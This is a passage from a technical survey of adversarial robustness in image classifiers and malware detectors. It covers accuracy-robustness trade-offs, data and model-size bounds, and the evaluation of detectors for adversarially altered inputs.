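Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. After the attack, the weak features of a malicious input look exactly like those of a harmless one, while the strong feature usually still indicates "malicious". Among unaltered inputs, the strong and weak features conflict only when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of unaltered inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, 95% of inputs have this conflict, and following the strong feature in a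 fifth of them gives an accuracy of at most 19%. In general, a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so 96% clean accuracy allows at most 76%.

If attackers alter only malicious inputs, defending a detector reduces its accuracy by increasing false alarms. An attacked malicious input differs from a harmless one only in its strong feature, which is +1 for 95% of malicious inputs and 5% of harmless ones, so the detection rate under attack is at most 19 times the false positive rate. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 1.9% of attacked inputs, and catching 95% of them requires a false positive rate of 5%.

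More training data would not change any of these figures, because they follow from the distribution. But the argument holds only if every robust feature is imperfect and the attacker can move each weak feature by at least twice its average. Tsipras and colleagues offer some evidence that real data behaves similarly. On handwritten digits, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while a robust one ignored them. They also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on digits, when there were few training images, but reduced it on the full datasets.

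### Real images are further apart

In the example above, the two classes overlap, since a malicious input can by chance have the features of a harmless one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked whether classes also overlap in standard image collections, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. For every training image, the study found the nearest one with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm.

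| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

(For the last two datasets, they first set aside a few images that were duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy.)

If the attack budget is less than half the distance between classes, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input is perfectly accurate and robust. A CIFAR-10 image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. An attack of 0.031 leaves it at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the decision doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification, and that the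 example of Tsipras and colleagues assumes a budget far larger, relative to the distance between classes, than those used in practice.

The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image of each class, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is also a fairly weak condition, because almost any two photographs differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some colour value, which is enough to put them at least 0.212 apart. The result makes it plausible that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but gives little guidance on how to find one. It also does not apply to malware, where attackers may be able to give a malicious program nearly the same features as a harmless one.

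Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on poor generalization, meaning that networks do much better on training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 93% of training images under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 44% of test images. Without an attack, it correctly classified 99.8% of training images and 83.5% of test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for an ordinary network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the accuracy of one TRADES network under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing its accuracy on unattacked images. It didn't help plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack fell from 43.5% to 43.1%.

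### How much data a robust classifier needs

Even when a perfect robust classifier exists, there may not be enough data to learn it. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* with a task that they can make hard enough that a training set of any given size is too small.

The task for 50,000 training examples has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, and a fixed table assigns a label to each combination. The last feature has a tiny value, such as +0.01 or −0.01, and its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use the last feature to classify every example correctly, but an attacker can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the table, and 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of its entries. It can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages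 at most 50.6%. Each additional ±1 feature doubles the size of the table.

This is a worst case, because the labels in the table follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. To see whether real images have anything in common with it, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 into its principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained ordinary networks on only some of the 3,072 directions:

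| Directions kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

Most of the information that an ordinary network needs is therefore available in directions where images differ so little that a small attack can erase the differences. When the researchers kept only the first 16 directions and those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35% robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 thus contains fragile features like those in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. These results don't settle whether its sturdier features would be sufficient with more data.

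Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Extra computation alone helped much less. If the trend continued, going from their best result of 61.7% to 90% would take between five and six doublings, or about 2.5 million images. This estimate is probably optimistic, since they expect the gains to shrink at high accuracy, as they did on MNIST. LipNeXt's gains from generated images fit the same pattern.

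The architecture was not the main limit on accuracy. The same 1-Lipschitz design reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss function. Other 1-Lipschitz networks learned to classify nearly all training images with certificates and failed only on new images.

### How large the model has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness to the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). For n training examples with d features each, a model with p parameters that fits the data very closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

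√(nd/p)

Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the labels of n training examples, but fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes about nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so nd is about 154 million. The estimated minimum Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p) for a model with p parameters, is about 10 at 1.5 million parameters and 1 at 154 million.

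The proof starts from the fact that, on high-dimensional data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that a given function of this kind fits n random labels is therefore tiny, at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

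The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't enormous.
- The data satisfies isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant, or is a mixture of distributions that each satisfy it. Gaussian data has this property.
- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise would allow an honest predictor to.

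The third assumption requires the network to fit the noise, so a defender who stops training early may avoid the bound. Bubeck and Sellke mention this and cite Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping improves robustness. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid the bound.

They also estimate, in a passage they call highly speculative, that a good robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The estimate assumes that images effectively have about a hundredth as many dimensions as pixel values. No network in the ImageNet results above is that large (LipNeXt has two billion parameters), so the estimate remains untested.

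The formula describes how the requirement grows, but it is a poor guide to actual numbers. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the constants, which include a factor of 1/512 in both its version of the theorem and the original. With that factor, and Gaussian data of CIFAR-10's size, the theorem rules out a Lipschitz constant of 1 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. Dropping the isoperimetry assumption, as *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does, weakens the bound further. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bound for arbitrary data is of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

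The law also concerns the fit to training data, while a defender cares about new inputs. More and colleagues show that if a smooth model fits noisy labels too closely, its loss under attack is low on the training data but can't fall below the noise level on new data. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the training loss is 0.09 and an attack can move the output by at most 0.1. The loss under attack is then at most (√0.09 + 0.1)² = 0.16 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data, a gap of at least 0.09.

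### How far the best boundary moves

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound the distance between the decision boundary that is best under attack and the one that is best on unaltered inputs (the Bayes boundary). They assume the defender has unlimited data and can choose any boundary. Within any bounded region, they prove that the distance is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the largest change the attacker can make to an input, and at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. Earlier work had a bound of ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. That bound is nearly useless in high dimensions. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, it gives 0.96, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for the new bounds, leaving out the constants.

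Such a shift can reduce accuracy very little, as an example with a one-feature detector shows. Suppose 90% of files are harmless, with scores averaging 0, and 10% are malicious, with scores averaging 2. Both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold on unaltered files is 2.10. If an attacker can move any score by 0.1 in either direction, the best threshold rises to 2.22. This raises the error rate on unaltered files only from 7.01% to 7.06%, because the higher threshold prevents almost as many false alarms as it adds missed malicious files.

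The result requires two classes whose densities vary continuously and cross cleanly at the boundary. It does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because the strong feature there takes only two values. The constants also depend on the data. In the TRADES paper's example, the label alternates in stripes of width ε, so a shift of order ε crosses a whole stripe.

With a finite training set, the result of Morris and colleagues requires at least about ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. For ten features, ε = 0.1 and C = 2, that is 10²⁰ examples. The theorem and the work of Prach and Lampert are compatible because a robust classifier close to the most accurate one can exist even when finding it would take more data than anyone could collect.

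### The measured gap

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, using published accuracies for ordinary models. The gaps below are averages in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets.

| Benchmark and budget | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap to the same architecture only | Gap to the best ordinary model |
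|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 (96) | 7.9 (41) | 12.0 (98) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 (20) | 4.0 (9) | 7.7 (20) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 (38) | 14.0 (10) | 29.5 (38) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 (30) | 8.5 (30) | 17.9 (30) |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model reflects differences in architecture and training data as well as the accuracy lost to robustness, so comparisons between matching architectures are more informative. But Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models. Another 94 have a proxy, a related architecture with a published accuracy, and two have no match. WideResNet-70-16, a popular choice for robust training, has the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 as its proxy. The larger network would probably do better with ordinary training, in which case this comparison understates the accuracy lost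 to robustness. One robust model beats its proxy by 0.17 points on the ℓ2 benchmark.

Restricting the comparison to exact matches also changes which models it includes. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but only 10 of the 38 models remain. Even exact matches may differ in training data, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data. ImageNet has the most reliable figure, because all 30 models have an exact match and 29 used no extra data. (Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict these tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, which can't be right, since the best system reaches 93.6%.)

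The most robust models are also more accurate than the average robust model. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the ten most robust have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 74.9% and 66.6%. This is consistent with the trade-off in TRADES, where raising β made one network more robust and less accurate, because a larger network with more data can improve on both measures. The defender then faces a new trade-off, but with higher accuracy and robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same for generated data in their compute scaling study.

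A 7.6-point drop in accuracy can nearly triple the number of mistakes users see. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 96% accurate and its robust counterpart is 88.4% accurate, the error rate rises from 4% to 11.6%.

### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

A defender can recover much of the lost accuracy by running an ordinary network alongside a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine the two networks' probabilities for each class:

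(1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

where α is at least one half. The method relies on a pattern that they observed in many robust networks, which are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks lack this property, since an attack can make them almost certain of a wrong answer. The mixture therefore counts only the ordinary network's top choice, giving it a probability of 1, and ignores how confident that network was.

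Suppose a detector gives a robust network a weight of α = 0.6 and an ordinary network the remaining 0.4. It flags a file if the combined probability of "malicious" is above one half. If an attack on a malicious file lowers the ordinary network's probability to 0 but the robust network gives 0.9, the total is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the detector flags the file. If the robust network wrongly gives a harmless file 0.6 and the ordinary network correctly gives 0, the total is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the detector avoids a false alarm.

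The mixture is easier to evade than the robust network alone. An attacker who has fooled the ordinary network only needs to push the robust network's probability below 0.83 instead of 0.5. The loss of robustness therefore depends on how many attacked files have probabilities between these two values.

To reduce that number, Bai and colleagues change the robust network's confidence without changing its decisions. They standardise its class scores, push the low ones towards zero and raise the rest to a power, which increases large margins more than small ones. They search 512 combinations of three settings for the one that leaves the fewest confident mistakes on clean images, with α set to keep a chosen share of the robust network's correct decisions under attack. Neither network needs retraining. The search takes about ten seconds on a laptop, but it first requires an attack on 1,000 images,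 which took about an hour for CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the leading robust model and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.87 points. An ordinary gradient attack could have overstated the robustness, because the ordinary network's top choice changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Bai and colleagues designed adaptive attacks. Their evidence is still empirical, although a proof guarantees that the mixture keeps any decision on which the robust network stays confident enough for every perturbation within the attack budget.

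The designer of a two-class detector would have to leave out the method's standardisation step, because standardising two scores always turns them into +1 and −1, which erases the confidence the method depends on. The detector would also have to run two networks on every file.

### Certified models and unlike budgets

Certified training usually lowers clean accuracy more than adversarial training does. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Mao and colleagues, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points, while the certified method MTL-IBP lowered it by 37 points.

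The published results for Lipschitz networks look much better than this, but they use a different perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy, while the best network in the scaling study has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack. LipNeXt's certificates cover an ℓ2 distance of 36/255, or 0.14. The scaling study's network was tested against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about twelve times as large.

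The smaller distance allows a single colour value to change by 36 steps, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8. The test at the smaller distance is therefore not simply an easier version of the other, and the two results can't be ranked. A fair comparison would test both networks on the same set of changes and run AutoAttack on the Lipschitz network as well.

### What a small loss means for a detector

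Image benchmarks have about the same number of pictures in each class, but a malware scanner checks mostly harmless files. Suppose it checks a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, and catches 95% of those. Precision is the share of alarms that are real.

| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 |
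| Precision | 49% | 9% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Overall accuracy falls by less than one point, but the share of alarms that are real threats falls from one in two to about one in eleven. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the total checking time rises from about 160 hours to more than 900. Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never flags anything would also score 99.9%.

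A modest loss of accuracy on a balanced test set can accompany a tenfold rise in false positives. Suppose the scores of harmless and malicious files follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and robust training reduces the distance between their means from 4.74 to 3.97. With equal numbers of each kind of file and a threshold halfway between the means, accuracy falls from 99.1% to 97.6%. At a threshold that catches 95% of malicious files, the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the rate is held at 0.1%, the robust detector catches only 81% of malicious files. The accuracy gaps that Bunzel measured are larger than 1.5 percentage points, but they come from tasks with 10 to 1,000 classes and don't translate directly into false positive rates.

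In Chen and colleagues' PDF experiments, the false positive rate was 0.07% for the ordinary network and 1.78% for the monotone trees. At those rates, the 999,000 harmless files in this example would produce about 700 and 17,800 false alarms, respectively.

Whether a robust detector catches more malware than an ordinary one depends on what share of their files attackers alter. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary detector catches 95% of unaltered malicious files and 5% of altered ones, while a robust detector catches 81% and 60%. The robust detector catches more once attackers alter more than about a fifth of their files. The share of altered files can rise quickly, because a single tool that evades the ordinary detector is useful to every attacker who obtains it.

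## Detectors of adversarially altered inputs

Making a classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defender can avoid this by leaving an accurate classifier unchanged and adding an adversarial-input detector to reject inputs that look altered. A photo service, for example, could send rejected uploads to a human reviewer. Against informed attackers, however, detecting that a picture has been altered is almost as hard as working out what the original showed.

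### Ten add-ons against informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten add-ons for detecting altered inputs against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six were much less effective than their designers had claimed, even when the attacker didn't know they existed. One, which uses the classifier's internal features, caught 99% of images made with simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of unaltered images.

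Against an attacker who had the weights of both models, five add-ons provided no extra robustness, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the defeated designs was a separate network trained to tell altered digits from unaltered ones. It had caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the add-on into a single function with eleven scores. The first ten are the classifier's scores for the ten digits, and the eleventh is

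(D + 1) · (highest of the ten scores)

where D is positive when the add-on considers the image altered. Suppose the highest digit score is 8. If D is 0.5, the eleventh score is 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it is 4 and loses. An image that gets a wrong digit from the combined function has therefore fooled both models, and an ordinary gradient attack can search for one. The attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

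Another add-on runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout) and rejects the image if the answers vary. This construction failed against it, with 60% of the altered images still caught. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the average loss over many random draws, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. Dropout was still the best of the ten detectors. On CIFAR-10, it made the change needed for a successful attack about five times larger, although people couldn't see even the larger change.

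Some add-on detectors relied on quirks of the data. One used the smallest principal components of digit images, which differed between altered and real digits only because the borders of the original images are almost always black and the attacks left faint marks there. An attacker can leave the borders unchanged, and the difference did not appear on CIFAR-10. Another rejected images whose internal features looked untypical of their class, but on CIFAR-10 the altered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

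### From rejection at ε to classification at ε/2

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the difficulty extends beyond these ten designs. The paper treats the classifier and its add-on as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Rejecting the clean input counts as an error, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

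Any such system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the system is robust on an image x at 8/255, and an attacker has moved x by at most 4/255 to reach x̂. The search always finds an accepted input, because x itself lies within 4/255 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds is within 4/255 of x̂, and so within 8/255 of x, where the system labels every input it accepts correctly. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255.

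The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a system that is robust with rejection at ε, by rejecting any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. If the system accepted an altered input with the wrong label, every point within ε/2 of it would have that label, including the point halfway back to the original. But that halfway point is also within ε/2 of the original, so the robust classifier labels it correctly, which is a contradiction. The system also rejects clean inputs on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

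### What the reduction rules out

The search in step 2 is usually infeasible. For a neural network, it requires solving a nonconvex problem over thousands of features, which no known method does reliably. A gradient search might find an accepted input, whose label would then be correct, but it might also miss every such input. The classifier is therefore useful for checking claims but impractical as a defence.

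The check is persuasive because the construction needs no additional training data. Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robust classification, and Tramèr sees no clear way for unlimited computation at test time to make up for it, though nobody has proved that it can't. Still, if a claim about rejection implies a classifier far better than any known one, either the designers have made a breakthrough they didn't recognise or they tested their detector with too weak an attack.

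Tramèr makes the comparison by adding up an add-on detector's false positive rate, its miss rate under attack and the classifier's ordinary error. For one CIFAR-10 system, these were 20%, 19% and 5% at an ℓ2 distance of 4, so its claimed robust accuracy with rejection was at least 56%. The best classifier at a distance of 2 had a robust accuracy of 10%. Of the 14 published defences he checked this way, 12 implied a classifier better than the best available in 2021. The table shows some of the 14, including one whose claim passes the check.

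| Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the claim at 20/255 plausible. It implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey reaches about 75% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Most of the 14 defences had been tested only against fixed attacks that didn't target the add-on. Passing the check proves little, because a system whose claimed robustness is modest can still fail under a better attack.

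Certified systems, whose results don't depend on the strength of an attack, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified system with rejection reached 37% at twice that size, 8/255.

Limits on robust classifiers also apply to systems that can reject inputs, but for changes twice as large. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the limit for changes of 0.6 becomes a limit for changes of 1.2.

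The reduction doesn't limit malware detectors or generated-image detectors as such. When a malware detector flags a malicious file, it is classifying the file correctly, not declining to classify it. If a company adds an adversarial-input detector to its malware scanner and blocks every file that either flags, the pair is an ordinary two-class detector. An attacker has to get a malicious file past both, and every harmless file that the added detector rejects is a false alarm. The pair's detection rate at ε is already that of a classifier at ε, so the reduction's halving of ε doesn't apply.

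The proof also requires a measure of distance that is the same in both directions and where two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. An attacker who can append bytes to a program but can't remove them violates the first condition. Tramèr notes that adversarial patches, which alter one block of adjacent pixels, violate the second.

### One add-on per class

Adversarial training can be applied to the add-on instead of the classifier. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, a method also known as GAT, train a separate add-on for each class. If the classifier labels a picture "dog", the dog add-on decides whether to accept it. That add-on learns from two groups of pictures:

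- real dogs, left unaltered, which it should accept;
- pictures of everything else, altered by PGD to look as acceptable to it as possible, which it should reject.

The training attack alters only pictures in the second group, because an attacker gains nothing by making a real dog look suspicious. It ignores whether an altered picture would fool the classifier, so it covers more pictures than a real attacker could use. Its exact worst-case loss would therefore be an upper bound on the loss from real attacks. Yin and colleagues describe this as a performance guarantee, but PGD only approximates the worst case, so the guarantee is unproven.

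Their evaluation was adaptive. They first tried the combined function that had defeated the earlier add-ons, but the search tended to get stuck while the add-on was still rejecting the image. They then switched to an attack that targets the classifier until the label is wrong and then targets the add-ons. They report that the average ℓ2 change needed for a successful attack rose from 1.1 (the figure for dropout) to 1.5 on CIFAR-10, and from 3.68 to 5.65 on handwritten digits.

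The reduction casts doubt on GAT's claim on CIFAR-10. By Tramèr's calculation, the claim amounts to at least 90% accuracy with rejection at an ℓ2 distance of 1.7, which implies a classifier with 90% accuracy at 0.85. The best classifier in 2021 had 66% accuracy at that distance, and the best model in Bunzel's survey reaches only 87.3% at the easier distance of 0.5. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the average distance of 1.5. If 90% of images resist every change up to 1.7, the average must be at least 1.53, and it would be that low only if nearly all of those images failed just beyond 1.7. Different rejection thresholds might explain the mismatch, but a stronger attack would probably lower the 90%.

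### RADAR

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, keep the classifier fixed and train a single add-on detector on images altered to fool both models. At each step, their method (RADAR) searches within the budget for a change that raises both the classifier's loss on the true label and the add-on's loss on the label "altered", then updates the add-on. Training also needs clean images, because otherwise the add-on could minimise its loss by labelling every image "altered".

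The attacker's two aims can conflict. Suppose an image has two features, and the best direction to change them is (1, 0) for fooling the classifier and (−1, 1) for evading the add-on. The sum of these directions is (0, 1), which makes no progress against the classifier. RADAR therefore uses two attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues published in 2021. One optimises only for the aims not yet achieved. The other removes from each direction the part that lies along the opposing one. In the example, this changes the step against the classifier to (0.5, 0.5), which still makes progress and, for a small step, leaves the add-on's score unchanged.

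Lapid and colleagues report much better detection of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, using six architectures for the add-on detector. Their attacker has full access to both the classifier and the detector, which is the right threat model. They also say that protecting the detector eliminates the trade-off between clean and robust classification. The reduction gives reason to doubt this, because a system that made few errors on clean or attacked images at ε would imply that an equally accurate robust classifier exists at ε/2. The classifier keeps its accuracy, but the detector can still reject clean images. A high average detection score is therefore not enough to test the claim, which requires the classifier's error and the detector's false positive and miss rates, all at the same threshold.

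### A second network that checks the first

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, to recover the true label of images that fool the original. The verifier then checks each prediction. If the classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability below a threshold, the system rejects the image. They set the threshold separately for each class so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

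The method also makes the training images resemble the target class in the classifier's internal features. For each class, it selects up to 256 features that distinguish real members from altered images that pass for members, and it penalises altered images whose features don't match those of real members. It uses these "signatures" only in training.

The evaluation attacked every add-on directly, using that add-on's own score. The table shows how many successful attacks the system accepted. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 3.

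| Dataset | Verifier, ℓ∞ | Four simpler add-ons, ℓ∞ | Verifier, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 98.0–100% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 97.0–98.6% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 99.7–100% | 37.6% |

The verifier is clearly better than the simpler add-ons, but it still accepts more than half of the ℓ∞ attacks. It was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks and offers almost no protection against ℓ2 attacks on two of the three datasets. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the benefit. In one CIFAR-10 run, removing it raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing the signatures improved detection, lowering the share of accepted attacks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison from 57.2% to 51.1%, but the verifier then classified clean images less accurately.

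These claims are modest enough to be plausible under the reduction. Subtracting the classifier's 7% error, the 5.6% false positive rate and the 57.2% of attacks that the detector accepted from 100% leaves at least 30% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. The reduction converts this to the same robust accuracy without rejection at 4/255, where the best classifier in 2021 had 79%. The attacks were adaptive, but each targeted one preset wrong class. An attacker who could choose the easiest of the nine wrong classes would probably do better.

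The verifier doesn't look like a good substitute for a robust classifier either. Its robust accuracy can't be much above 42%, because more than half of the correctly classified images can be altered to pass. A ResNet-18 of the same type in the tests by Gonçalves and colleagues reached 44.3% under AutoAttack without rejecting anything. The verifier does preserve the original classifier's 93% clean accuracy, minus the clean images it rejects.

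### Rejecting small margins

The design approach derives the add-on from a Lipschitz bound. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a change of length ε can't close a margin larger than √2·L·ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If an attacker changes the label by moving x to x̂, at most ε away, then moving back to x changes the label again, so the margin at x̂ is at most √2·L·ε. The add-on rejects every input with a margin up to this bound, so it catches every successful attack within the budget. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, it rejects every input with a margin up to about 0.42.

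The rule also rejects clean inputs with small margins. On SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant of 1, it rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1. Zhang and colleagues compare this with rejecting every input whose certified radius is below ε, which they report rejects 59.0% at 0.3. But the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L, so the two rules should be identical, and the difference must come from how the radii were calculated. The network may bound each score separately, in which case changes in two scores could reduce the margin by 2ε, and a threshold based on √2 would be too low for the certificate to hold.

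Their proof gives a stronger result that would allow fewer false alarms. The margins at x and x̂ sum to at most √2·L·ε, so they can't both exceed half of that. A defender could therefore halve the threshold and still protect every clean input that the system accepts, as in the converse of Tramèr's reduction. By the figures above, protection at ε = 1 would then produce 58.5% false positives instead of 95.0%. The attacker would have to start from an input that the system would have rejected anyway.

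The reduction gives no reason to doubt the SortNet results. Because 58.5% of clean images are rejected at a radius of 0.5, robust accuracy with rejection is at most 41.5%, so the reduction implies a classifier with at most 41.5% robust accuracy at 0.25. LipNeXt already exceeds this, with a certified accuracy of 68.6% at 0.28 without rejecting any images.

### Without a known Lipschitz constant

Most networks have no useful Lipschitz bound, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each input. The add-on runs a ten-step attack on the input z, staying within ε, and ends at z′. With q for the margin of the class originally predicted for z, the estimate and the test are

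L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2·ε)

reject z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε

Substituting the first line into the second gives q(z′) ≤ 0. The add-on therefore rejects an input exactly when its own short attack can change the label. This makes sense because the original of an altered input is always nearby and has a different label. A second version also looks for a nearby point with a large margin and uses it to improve the estimate.

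Adversarial training of the classifier helps so much because clean images are often easy to attack too. The table shows results for the second version on VGG16, a CIFAR-10 network. Detection is the share of successful attacks that the add-on rejected.

| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary training: detection | False positives | Adversarial training: detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 99.0% | 4.0% |
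| 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 99.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 75.8% | 99.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 32.2% |

The attacks used to measure these detection rates targeted only the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the ordinary network with a method that searches for the wrong label with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, this attack never evaded the add-on. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.5, it fooled the classifier on 46.6% of images and evaded the first version of the add-on on 2.8%.

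This attack isn't fully adaptive. A large margin makes the add-on's ten-step search harder, but an informed attacker would look directly for a misclassified input from which that search fails. Gradient masking, usually a problem for attackers, would help them here by misleading the defender's search. Until someone tries such an attack, the near-perfect detection rates are weak evidence of robustness.

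The certificate provides little assurance in this setting. Checking it requires the original image, which a deployed add-on does not have. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 62–82% of successful attacks were both rejected and certified, but the share fell to 3–31% under the large-margin attack. A more thorough search raised it back to at least 67.5%, but required more computation and produced more false positives.

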